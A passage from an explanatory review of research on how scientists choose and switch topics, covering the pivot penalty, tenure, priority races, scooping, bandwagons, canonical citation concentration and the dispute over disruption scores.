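| Replace each subject with a random one | Most physicists appeared to change a great deal |

Physicists stay close to their starting point partly because they return to the same subjects repeatedly and partly because their new subjects are similar to their old ones. But they do drift, and their early and late work is less alike than it would be if they had written the same papers in random order. They tend to return to subjects they studied recently and leave older ones behind.

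Jia and colleagues roughly reproduced the pattern with a simple simulation in which a scientist walks along a beach, stepping left or right at random. Some spots have piles of shells. Each shell she picks up represents a paper, and shells from nearby spots have similar topics. The simulation doesn't include career concerns, so the pattern alone is not evidence that scientists are cautious. It could arise simply because people start each project from where the last one ended. But caution could produce the same pattern, so real scientists may still be cautious.

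The study probably underestimates how often scientists make large changes of topic. A physicist who moved to biology and stopped publishing in physics journals would be included only if she had already published 16 papers in them, and even then the data would not include her biology papers.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that physicists who started their careers more recently were more likely to switch topics from one paper to the next. The number of topics per career hardly changed, however, so this finding need not contradict the results above. The study covered 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in the same society's journals and used the clusters of papers with shared references described earlier as topics. Physicists typically had about four topics, not counting clusters of one or two papers, and for half of them the three largest topics accounted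 for more than 70% of their papers.

Two invented physicists show how someone can switch constantly without going anywhere. Each publishes twelve papers on topics X, Y and Z.

| | Order of papers | Switches | Change from first three papers to last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic at a time | XXXX YYYY ZZZZ | 2 of 11 | Complete |
| Alternating | XYZ XYZ XYZ XYZ | 11 of 11 | None |

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that physicists now switch between topics more often than they used to. Its topics are narrower than the 67 that Jia and colleagues used, so a physicist can switch between two lines of work on superconductivity without changing her main subject code. The two studies are compatible if physicists now move back and forth more often within a fairly small area.

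Some of this switching may occur without any change in a scientist's interests. For example, the head of a large group can publish on three topics in a month because three students finished at once. Physicists switched most often around the twentieth year of their careers, when many were probably running groups. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012) found a similar progression among 43 physicists who study solids and liquids. They worked on one problem area as doctoral students, often unconnected to what they did later. They tried several areas as postdocs and dropped the ones that yielded little. As professors, they had a more stable set of topics and led the work of students and postdocs.

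This may also explain why the link between switching and productivity changes over a career. In the first twelve years, the most productive tenth of physicists switched less than average, but later they switched more. A young physicist who switches has to learn the new topic herself, whereas a professor can recruit a postdoc who already knows it. But productivity could instead cause the switching, since productive professors attract the money and students to work on several topics. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every career stage.

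### The pivot penalty

How often a scientist switches doesn't show how far she goes. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the distance between each paper and its author's earlier work by comparing the journals they cited. If **a** lists how often her earlier papers cited each journal, and **b** does the same for the new paper, then

pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

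We get **a** · **b** by multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results. The length |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Suppose our biologist's earlier papers cited a liver journal 40 times and a toxicology journal 30 times. Her new paper cites the toxicology journal 3 times and a statistics journal 4 times.

| | Liver journal | Toxicology journal | Statistics journal | Length |
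|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers (**a**) | 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| New paper (**b**) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Only the toxicology journal appears in both lists, so **a** · **b** is 30 × 3 = 90, and the pivot is 1 − 90/250 = 0.64. The pivot would be 0 if the new paper had cited the liver journal 4 times and the toxicology journal 3 times, and 1 if it had cited only the statistics journal.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. According to Nature Asia (2025), the team found a similar pattern in 1.7 million US patents.

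The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Part of it therefore arises because scientists who make large pivots tend to be cited less anyway. But the same scientist's papers also did worse when they were further from her previous work.

Hill and colleagues partly got around the publication filter by following preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. Journals published high-pivot preprints at a 35% lower rate. If the same were true of all manuscripts, each high-pivot manuscript would have only about a fifth of a low-pivot one's chance of becoming a published hit:

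(0.65 × 2.2%) / 7.4% ≈ 0.19.

This calculation is rough because it combines two different samples. It also leaves out projects that scientists abandoned before writing anything, and such projects may be more common after a large pivot.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave scientists in many fields the same urgent reason to change topic. Nature Asia reports that Covid papers generally had more impact than other papers because demand for information was high. But among Covid papers, impact fell markedly as scientists moved further from their previous fields.

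### Expertise, audience or selection

Newcomers might do worse because they know less. They may repeat old mistakes, miss important papers or ask questions specialists have already answered. They also lose much of their audience, since the people who know and trust their work are in another field. Or the scientists who switch may be those whose work was already going badly.

The Covid results suggest that choosing obscure topics is not the only reason newcomers do worse. But readers could still have preferred papers by virologists they had heard of. Scientists also weren't assigned to Covid research at random. Some of those who moved furthest from their earlier fields may have had little else to do while their laboratories were closed, and some may have written one quick paper without intending to stay.

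PhD applicants offer a useful comparison because they have had little time to build a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* examined 171,347 applications to one American university, 38.5% of which were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. Applicants who moved further from their previous subject had somewhat lower undergraduate grades, which supports the idea that people who pivot differ from those who don't. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized pivot graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time than those who had stayed in their field, after adjusting for grades and other differences.

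The most natural explanation for the slower progress is less training in the new subject. Connections may also matter. The admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new field, though the difference was not statistically significant with the study's main measure of distance.

However, students who had pivoted published about as many papers as other students and received about as many citations. Pivoting may do less harm before a researcher has an audience to lose. Or admissions committees may have rejected the weaker pivoters, which would mean the study compared unusually good pivoters with ordinary students. The students' papers may also not have been pivots in Hill and colleagues' sense. A chemist who starts a PhD in biology and publishes five papers there changed fields only once, before publishing any of them.

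I think lost expertise is probably part of the explanation, but we can't tell from these studies how large a part. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, which rules out permanent differences in ability but not changes in a person's circumstances. A scientist may switch topics because her old one has run out of good questions or because she has lost a grant, and her next papers might then have done badly whatever she worked on.

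The measure also has weaknesses. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarize The Unjournal's review of an earlier version of the study. The reviewer praised the data but questioned measuring pivots by the journals a scientist cites instead of by field. The concern is reasonable because a biologist who switches from citing one liver journal to citing its main competitor appears to have pivoted, and one who cites only *Nature* and *Science* can move from liver disease to coral reefs without appearing to pivot. If such errors were random, they would probably make the measured penalty too small. But they may not be random, and the reviewer also suggested that changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results.

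The reviewer's most important criticisms were that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that these benefits might come later. The measure makes later benefits hard to detect. Once a scientist has published several papers in a new field, those papers count as part of her earlier work, so her next paper in that field counts as a small pivot. If it does well, its success counts in favor of staying, although she could not have written it without moving.

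For example, suppose a scientist can write ten more papers. Her current topic is declining, and each paper on it has a 5% chance of being a hit. If she switches topics, her first two papers have a 2% chance each and the other eight have a 7% chance each.

| | Expected hits from ten papers |
|---|---|
| Stay | 10 × 5% = 0.50 |
| Move | 2 × 2% + 8 × 7% = 0.60 |

She should move, even though a study of individual papers would find a large penalty for moving. If she had only four papers left to write, she would do slightly better to stay. These numbers are invented.

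### Whether the penalty keeps people in place

Scientists rarely move far from their existing topics, and those who do tend to write less successful papers. Hill and colleagues measured how papers fared, not how scientists made decisions, so their results don't show that scientists stay because they expect this penalty. A scientist might never think about citations and stay because of her equipment or because she enjoys the topic. Such reasons may also explain why Myers found it so expensive to get scientists to move.

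Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied what scientists do when staying with a topic becomes harder. In the years around 2019, the US government investigated many scientists with links to China. The team compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had published at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with scientists in other countries.

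After the tensions began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. They also moved further from their previous topics, by a measure like Hill and colleagues'. They did so even before they won any new grants, so they weren't just carrying out projects a funder had picked. Scientists who had moved further lost less funding, even though pivoting was again associated with fewer citations.

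This suggests that scientists will accept a citation penalty if the disadvantages of staying are large enough. But some apparent pivots may have been changes of co-authors, not topic. If a materials scientist stops working with colleagues in Beijing, her papers may cite different journals because those colleagues no longer suggest references. Li and colleagues found the same result when they measured topics by the share of references that overlapped with earlier papers, but losing a co-author could affect that measure too.

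Switching topics didn't protect everyone's funding. In the fields most exposed to the tensions, such as nanotechnology, scientists who switched lost even more. Senior scientists who switched kept more of their funding, but junior ones saw no such benefit, even though there were signs that they switched more often. Senior scientists may find it easier to persuade a panel that they can do something new because they have a longer record to point to.

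### Before and after tenure

Tenure is the permanent job that successful American professors get after a trial period. Universities often defend it by arguing that it frees professors to take risks. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 professors who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. They grouped each professor's papers into topics by shared references.

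Almost all the professors kept at least one of their old topics after tenure, about two-thirds took up a new one, and about a third dropped one. In every discipline, they published less and less on the topics they had studied before tenure. In laboratory fields such as biology, they still published at a high rate overall, because papers on new topics made up for the decline.

After tenure, professors' papers also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, and a smaller share of them became hits. Tenure may have made the professors bolder, but they were also getting older, and many would have found new topics over five years in any job. Tripodi and colleagues call the result a correlation. The number of papers changed sharply around the year of tenure, whereas novelty rose without an obvious break, which makes tenure a less convincing cause of the novelty. However, a bold project can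 take several years to be published, which would blur any sudden change.

One of their results seems to conflict with the pivot penalty. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers on the new topic were more likely to become hits than papers written at the same time on the old topic. The professors had achieved their best results before tenure, on the old topic.

The comparison includes only professors whose new topics produced a group of related papers, so it leaves out anyone who tried a new topic, published one disappointing paper and gave up. Many of the new topics may also have been close to the old ones. The comparison still shows why the average pivot penalty is a poor guide for someone who is running out of good ideas on her topic. She should compare the new topic with the papers she could write on her old topic now, not with the ones that made her reputation.

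### Age and new ideas

In biomedicine, papers by younger researchers are more likely to build on recent ideas, though we might expect the opposite if professors become more adventurous after tenure. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) found this by analysing the text of 20 million research articles in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*. They looked for common phrases of one to three words in titles and abstracts and checked when each had first appeared in MEDLINE, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). They counted a paper as trying out a new idea if it used a phrase soon after the phrase first appeared.

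Tripodi and colleagues measured a different kind of novelty. A professor's work can be novel because it combines two old ideas for the first time, and a doctoral student's because it applies the latest gene-editing technique to a standard question. The two studies also compared people at different career stages, since Tripodi and colleagues included only professors who eventually got tenure, not students or postdocs.

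A young scientist can work on something new without pivoting. Someone who starts a PhD in the year a technique appears can learn it as her first method, while her supervisor would have to put aside twenty years of experience with the old one. She could then stay with it for a decade, rarely switching topics, and still use newer ideas than he does.

The papers most likely to try out new ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the experiments and the last author usually runs the laboratory. The first author may have brought the new idea, or the last author may have already wanted to try it and found someone willing to learn the method.

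## Competition and crowding on popular topics

When a new technique or discovery opens up a good problem, many scientists may notice it at once. They then have to consider who else will work on it, because whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit. Sociologists and philosophers call this the priority rule. It attracts scientists to important problems, where being first earns the most credit, but also gives them a reason to avoid crowded ones, where someone else will probably be first.

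### Ten researchers and two approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that scientists who want fame may serve science better than those who only want the truth. He imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to look for the structure of an important molecule. If they all sensibly pick the method more likely to work, nobody tries the other, and they all fail if the method they picked doesn't work.

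Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem, and at most one approach is right. With *n* researchers working on it, the first approach succeeds with probability 0.6*n*/(*n* + 2) and the second with probability 0.3*n*/(*n* + 2). The first is twice as likely to succeed with the same number of researchers, but on either approach each extra researcher raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The last two columns of the table assume that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to get the credit.

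| Researchers on first and second approach | Chance that someone solves the problem | Chance of credit for each researcher on the first | Chance of credit for each researcher on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.500 | 5.0% | – |
| 8 and 2 | 0.630 | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.647 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 6 and 4 | 0.650 | 7.5% | 5.0% |

The best split is six researchers on the first approach and four on the second, but it won't last if researchers want credit. Each researcher on the second approach has a 5% chance of credit and would have a 6.7% chance if she moved to the first. After one moves, the split is 7 and 3, and nobody can improve their chance by moving again. Each of the three still on the second approach has a 6% chance, and would have the same chance as the eighth person on the first. Because of this tie, a split of 8 and 2 is also stable, and researchers who all began on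 the first approach would stop switching when they reached it.

Researchers who seek credit crowd the first approach because some of the credit each one hopes for would otherwise go to a colleague. The seventh researcher on the first approach has a 6.7% chance of credit, but she raises the chance of a solution by only 1.7 percentage points, when she would have raised it by 2 points on the second. Still, the crowding is mild. It lowers the group's chance of a solution by 0.3 points if seven researchers settle on the first approach and three on the second, or by 2 points if they split 8 and 2. If all ten chose the more promising approach, the chance would fall by 15 points.

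Michael Strevens, another philosopher, defended the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that it suits problems where a second solution adds little to the first, because it gives no credit for coming second. The example above assumes that only one approach can be right, so there is never a second solution. If both could succeed independently, the best split would be 7 people on the stronger approach and 3 on the weaker. It makes sense to put fewer people on the weaker approach because some of its successes would be wasted when the stronger one had also solved the problem.

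### What makes crowding worse

Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the priority rule might fail to steer scientists to the right work. Small changes to the example show how this could happen.

Prestige is one possible cause. Suppose working on the first approach improves researchers' job prospects, and they each value this as much as a 3-percentage-point increase in their chance of credit. Nine researchers would then choose the first approach and one the second, and the chance of a solution would fall to 0.59. If they valued the better job prospects at more than 5 percentage points, all ten would choose the first approach.

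Scientists can also all stay on one approach because the other needs several people before it can work. Suppose the second approach has no chance with fewer than three researchers. If everyone is on the first, nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher noticed this problem and suggested giving laboratory heads enough power to move their whole group. A head who took three people to the second approach would raise each one's chance of credit from 5% to 6%.

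Imitation could do the most damage, because researchers who copied the majority could all end up on the weaker approach, with a 25% chance of solving the problem. Researchers seeking credit wouldn't stay there, since the first to leave would raise her own chance of credit from 2.5% to 20%.

Kitcher also assumed that researchers are equally able and have a reasonable idea of each approach's chances. He thought rough judgments would be enough, such as a sense that too many people are using a method. This seems plausible within a small specialty but less so for a new topic, where nobody knows how many others have started. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. A funder could, for instance, keep six researchers on the first approach and four on the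 second by making the second slightly more rewarding.

### Who joins a race

Scientists can also ignore a famous problem and carry on with their ordinary work. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled this choice. In their basic model, a scientist who enters the race can expect a payoff of

(*V* − *xd*) × *h*/*H* − *F*.

Here *V* is the credit for solving the problem, *d* is its difficulty and *F* is the cost of getting started. Her "scientific capital", *h*, includes her ability, money, staff and connections, and *H* is the total capital of everyone in the race. Her chance of winning is *h*/*H*. Finally, *x* is the value, per unit of capital and time, of the ordinary work she gives up.

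In one example, three linguists could try to decipher prehistoric symbols found in a cave. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. With *V* = 20, *d* = 5, *x* = 1 and *F* = 4, the payoff is 15*h*/*H* − 4.

| In the race | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Carol's payoff | Expected time to solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 11.0 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Alice and Bob | 6.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.33 |
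| Alice and Carol | 6.7 | – | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| All three | 3.9 | −0.05 | −0.8 | 0.26 |

If Alice and Bob enter, Carol does better by staying out. Alice and Carol could also race without Bob, but Bergstrom and colleagues consider this less likely, because Bob would lose very little by entering anyway. They therefore predict that big new problems will attract the scientists with the most capital.

It is harder to say whether two linguists are too many. When Bob joins, the racers' combined payoff falls from 11 to 7, and most of the credit he hopes for would otherwise have gone to Alice. But the expected time to a solution falls by a third. That might be well worth the lower payoff if they were trying to stop an epidemic, but not if nobody minds waiting a little longer to read the symbols. So a topic isn't overcrowded just because several groups are doing the same thing.

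Bergstrom and colleagues also found that publishing partial results can delay a full solution. In another example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, need to complete two stages to work out how a bacterium spread from songbirds to poultry. If they publish after the first stage, Elton drops out, because the second is expensive to start and Daniela would probably finish it first. If they can publish only a complete solution, both stay to the end. The expected time to a full solution is 2.44 units if they publish in stages and 2.31 if they don't. This is a weak argument for secrecy, because the difference is only about 5% and the faster route requires both of them to do the first stage. But the example does show that a rule about publishing can affect who works on a problem.

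### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Competition is unusually easy to study in their field because a public database, the Protein Data Bank, records who worked on each protein, when they did so, and several measures of the result's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these data to test whether important problems attract more competitors and whether competition leads to worse work.

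They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the predictions on what scientists knew before anyone had solved the structure, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th.

| | Difference for the more important proteins |
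|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from about 1.8 years |
| Quality of the structure | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein found that more important proteins attract more rivals, though they could detect a race for only about one in ten of even the most important ones. They would have missed any rival team that gave up early. They take the extra competition as a sign that researchers choose projects with citations in mind. That may be true, but a biologist who cared only about curing disease would also prefer important proteins.

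The difference in quality is better evidence that scientists care about being first. Accounting for the size of the structure reduced the gap by only about a tenth, so the difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain little of it. The same laboratory heads also produced worse structures when they worked on more important proteins, so the gap can't be fully explained by careless scientists being drawn to those proteins. Within a laboratory, the gap was about half a standard deviation, while the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

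Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of other scientists' structures. The quality of these groups' structures fell less as the proteins' importance rose than the quality of other scientists' structures did. If important proteins were just harder to solve, quality should have fallen by the same amount for both. In a survey experiment covering several fields, scientists who were led to believe that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

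Other scientists eventually made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This usually requires a completely new experiment, so it would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### What it costs to be scooped

How strongly the priority rule affects scientists' choices depends on the penalty for being "scooped", which means that a rival publishes first. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, scooped scientists get nothing. To measure the real penalty, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had separately deposited the same structure before any of them could see another's.

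Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. They still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations when it scooped a little-known one, but a little-known laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46%. The first to publish therefore does not get all the credit, and a famous laboratory risks less by entering a race.

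Structural biologists expect much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them and compared their answers with the database.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by being scooped | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations using the scientists' estimates and 0.6% using the database figures. If scientists act on their estimates, they may avoid popular problems, or rush their work on them, more than the measured loss justifies.

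However, these figures cover only teams that had already finished. Teams scooped earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, took 1.4 years longer to deposit one, often because they added more structures or further analysis of the protein's function. Teams that abandoned their projects may have left no record. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work. For novices the figure was 34%, so doctoral students have more reason than their supervisors to worry about rivals.

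### A bandwagon in cancer research

Structural biologists compete over single proteins, but whole fields can also crowd into a topic. Fujimura calls it a bandwagon when large numbers of people, laboratories and organizations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. Her study of cancer genes, described earlier, also covers why and when people joined the bandwagon.

The early joiners had different reasons. Some had spent years studying viruses that cause tumours in laboratory animals, but had learned little about human cancer. A review committee severely criticized the US government's large programme on cancer viruses in 1974, and officials broke it up in 1980. As funding for work on tumour viruses shrank, many of these scientists turned to related genes in normal cells. Molecular biologists had new techniques and wanted to enter cancer research. The director of the National Cancer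 Institute had to persuade Congress to fund research, and found that politicians listened when he told them that they carried cancer genes themselves.

Fujimura concluded that by 1984 researchers were joining the bandwagon mainly because it was a bandwagon. One senior scientist told her that new professors had to produce preliminary data quickly and cheaply to win a grant, so they took a small piece of a popular topic and avoided the difficult fundamental problems. Other topics lost support. The institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years, though its director said there were scientific reasons for this.

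Many of the scientists who took up cancer genes may not have been imitating others, because the early joiners had made the topic more rewarding for everyone who came later. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene, that a technician spent all her time making and sending them. By 1984 there were also grants, jobs and training courses. A young scientist could choose cancer genes for these reasons alone, without following fashion. Fujimura studied only one bandwagon, while it was still growing, so her account can't show how often bandwagons fade or whether late joiners regretted their choice.

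### Copying others or hearing the same news

A topic can become crowded through herding, in which scientists choose it because others have. It can also become crowded when many scientists respond separately to the same promising development. The number of papers rises in both cases, so publication counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

The difference matters because a herd's choice may reflect much less information than its size suggests. Suppose ten scientists each have a hunch about which of two approaches is right, and each hunch has a 70% chance of being correct. If they choose separately, about seven will pick the right approach. But suppose they choose in turn, seeing what the others have picked, and the first two pick A. A third whose own hunch favours B may reason that two hunches outweigh one, and pick A as well. Everyone after her can reason the same way, so all ten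 work on A based on only two hunches. When the first two agree, they are both wrong about 16% of the time. If all ten chose separately, a majority would pick the wrong approach only about 5% of the time.

The protein races are good evidence that teams chose the same problem independently. Most losing teams learned of their rivals only near the end of the project, so they can't have chosen the protein because the other team had. But both teams may have been following the same fashion. Hill and Stein's measure of importance includes the number of earlier papers on a protein, so part of what the teams responded to was other scientists' past interest. The rush into Covid-19 research is a simpler case, since scientists didn't need to see colleagues switching to know that the virus mattered.

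Fujimura's interviews provide different evidence because they record people's reasons. One student moved to a cancer gene because his professor had pointed out the funding, so he was responding to money and only indirectly to other scientists' choices. But people may not admit to following a fashion, or may not realize it.

An experiment could separate these explanations more cleanly. Researchers could describe the same project, with the same funding and tools, to two random groups of scientists, tell one group that many laboratories had recently started similar work, and ask everyone whether they would take it on. Greater interest among those told about rivals would suggest herding, while less interest would make fear of being scooped the likelier influence. Hill and Stein ran a similar survey experiment that randomly varied how important and how competitive a project seemed. But they report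 effects on how much competition scientists expected, how fast they would work and how many checks they would do, not on whether they would choose the project.

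## How growing fields fix on established work

A popular topic eventually attracts more papers than anyone can read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that this makes it harder for new ideas to catch on. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects such as oncology and applied physics. When more papers were published in a subject each year, a larger share of its citations went to its canon, the small set of works that a field keeps citing and building on.

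Chu and Evans propose two reasons. The first is that overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each paper on its merits and instead ask how it relates to works they already know. They are more likely to pass over a paper that doesn't resemble those works, so authors present their work as an extension of famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit.

The second reason is that new ideas compete for attention. Scientists often discover a paper through other papers' references, so attention to it spreads gradually. If too many papers appear at once, they disrupt each other's spread and none becomes known across the whole field. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where a grain dropped on a settled pile can start an avalanche across all of it, but grains poured on quickly cause small slides that interfere with one another.

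They made six predictions about years when a field publishes more papers, and the data supported all six. The figures below come from trends fitted to the data.

| Prediction | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most-cited papers get a larger share of new citations | Gini coefficient (0 if all papers get equal citations, 1 if one gets them all) | Rises to about 0.5 in the largest fields |
| The list of most-cited papers changes less | Rank correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's | 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year, 0.74 at 100,000 |
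| A new paper is less likely to join the canon | Chance of ever reaching the most-cited 0.1% | Falls |
| Papers that join the canon don't rise gradually | Median time to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years at 1,000 papers a year, under a year at 100,000 |
| Fewer papers disrupt earlier work | Share with a disruption score above zero | 49% at 1,000 papers a year, 13% at 100,000 |
| Fewer papers are highly disruptive | Share with a disruption score in the top 5% overall | 8.8% at 1,000 papers a year, 0.6% at 100,000 |

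Electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, shows how citations shifted as a field grew.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

However, the top 1% includes more papers as the pool of citable papers grows. If the pool that engineers could cite also grew tenfold, so did the number of papers in the top 1%, and their average share of the field's citations fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Citations became more unequal, but engineers weren't necessarily relying on fewer papers than before.

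Some of the extra stability in the top 50 is probably statistical too. In a small field, the 20th and 21st papers might receive 12 and 11 citations in a year, and a couple of citations either way would swap them. In a large field, they might receive 1,200 and 1,100, and chance would rarely change their order.

### Size or age

Fields usually grow as they get older, so it is hard to tell whether size or age makes them fix on established work. Chu and Evans admit that they can't rule out age. A young field might try many approaches, settle on one that works, and then grow because it works, in which case the canon would have caused the growth.

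To separate the effect of a field's size from that of time, Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, adjusted for the year and for lasting differences between fields. After these adjustments, publishing ten times as many papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.25 for the same increase. Size therefore still seems to matter, but time and differences between fields may account for well over half of the raw relationship.

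Individual authors also change what they cite as their field grows, so the change doesn't come only from newcomers who learned different habits. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-1% paper when the field was ten times larger. The field's current size mattered much more than its size when the author started publishing.

### Citing the canon without studying it

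A 1976 paper by M. M. Bradford, which describes a quick way to measure how much protein a sample contains, has been the most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982. Chu and Evans concede that the field has kept advancing since then. Citations to Bradford's paper don't show how varied the research is, because a hundred biologists using the method would add a hundred citations whether they studied a hundred different proteins or all studied the same one.

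Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) concluded that methods papers like this couldn't explain the whole pattern, at least in physics. The most-cited papers in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* don't describe methods, and one of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But physicists can also cite a discovery for many purposes.

If Chu and Evans are right that authors cite famous papers to reassure reviewers, citations will become concentrated even if topics don't, so citations are a doubtful guide to problem choice. For example, a sociologist can cite Marx in a paper about food-delivery apps. The gene studies are better evidence that scientists' topics are concentrated, because they track which genes biologists study rather than which papers they cite.

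New papers may also get more attention than the theory suggests. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that the share of papers with no citations in their first two years has fallen steadily in every discipline it examined. This is consistent with Chu and Evans, since a paper can be cited a few times without joining the canon. But a scientist deciding whether to work on something unfamiliar may care more about having some readers than about writing one of the most-cited 0.1% of papers.

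### The dispute over disruption

The last two predictions in the table depend on a disruption score, which has since become controversial. Like Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure of disruption for grants, it assumes that authors stop citing work that a new paper has made obsolete. The score is

(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *B* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1. If *F* is 6, *B* is 2 and *R* is 12, the score is 4/20, or 0.2.

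Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated this score for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010, using citations from the five years after each paper appeared. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, but scientists published many more papers of other kinds, which lowered the average. Park and colleagues also found that researchers were citing a narrower range of work, older papers, and more of their own papers. All three changes were associated with lower disruption.

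In August 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who argued that missing data had caused most of the decline. If a database has lost the reference list of the paper in the example, all eight papers that cite it seem to cite none of its references, and the other twelve drop out of the calculation. The score rises from 0.2 to 8/8, or 1. According to The Economist, the original analysis included around 970,000 papers with a score of 1, most of which had no recorded references. The critics checked a random sample of 100 such papers and found that 93 actually had references. These errors were more common among older papers, so they made early science look more disruptive than it was.

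Park and colleagues replied in the same issue. In an earlier version of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk objected that the critics had relied on a free database that included many items that aren't research, such as obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides. They also applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data and still found a significant fall in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

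Both sides can claim some support from the adjusted fall of 0.082. It is only about a fifth of the falls first reported for the social and physical sciences, though missing references may not explain the whole difference, because the adjustment also accounts for changes in citation habits. Park and colleagues stress that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on a scale that goes up to 1. The two sides still disagree about whether the critics correctly reconstructed the original data. Vincent Ginis, who led the critical study, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that the study's results don't show science becoming more groundbreaking either.

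The score can also fall because scientists cite more papers. If *R* in the example rises from 12 to 32, the score halves to 0.1, even though later papers cite the work just as they did before. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that this citation inflation should lower the average score over time. It is also a problem for Chu and Evans, because large fields produce many more papers that could cite a paper's references.

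*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of trends in disruption, a large majority of which reported a decline. Some used the text of patents or similarities between products instead of citations. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote the 2023 study, and many of the 105 studies share a database, so the findings are not all independent. One exception found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, even though the field was growing very quickly, which suggests that growth doesn't always entrench old work.

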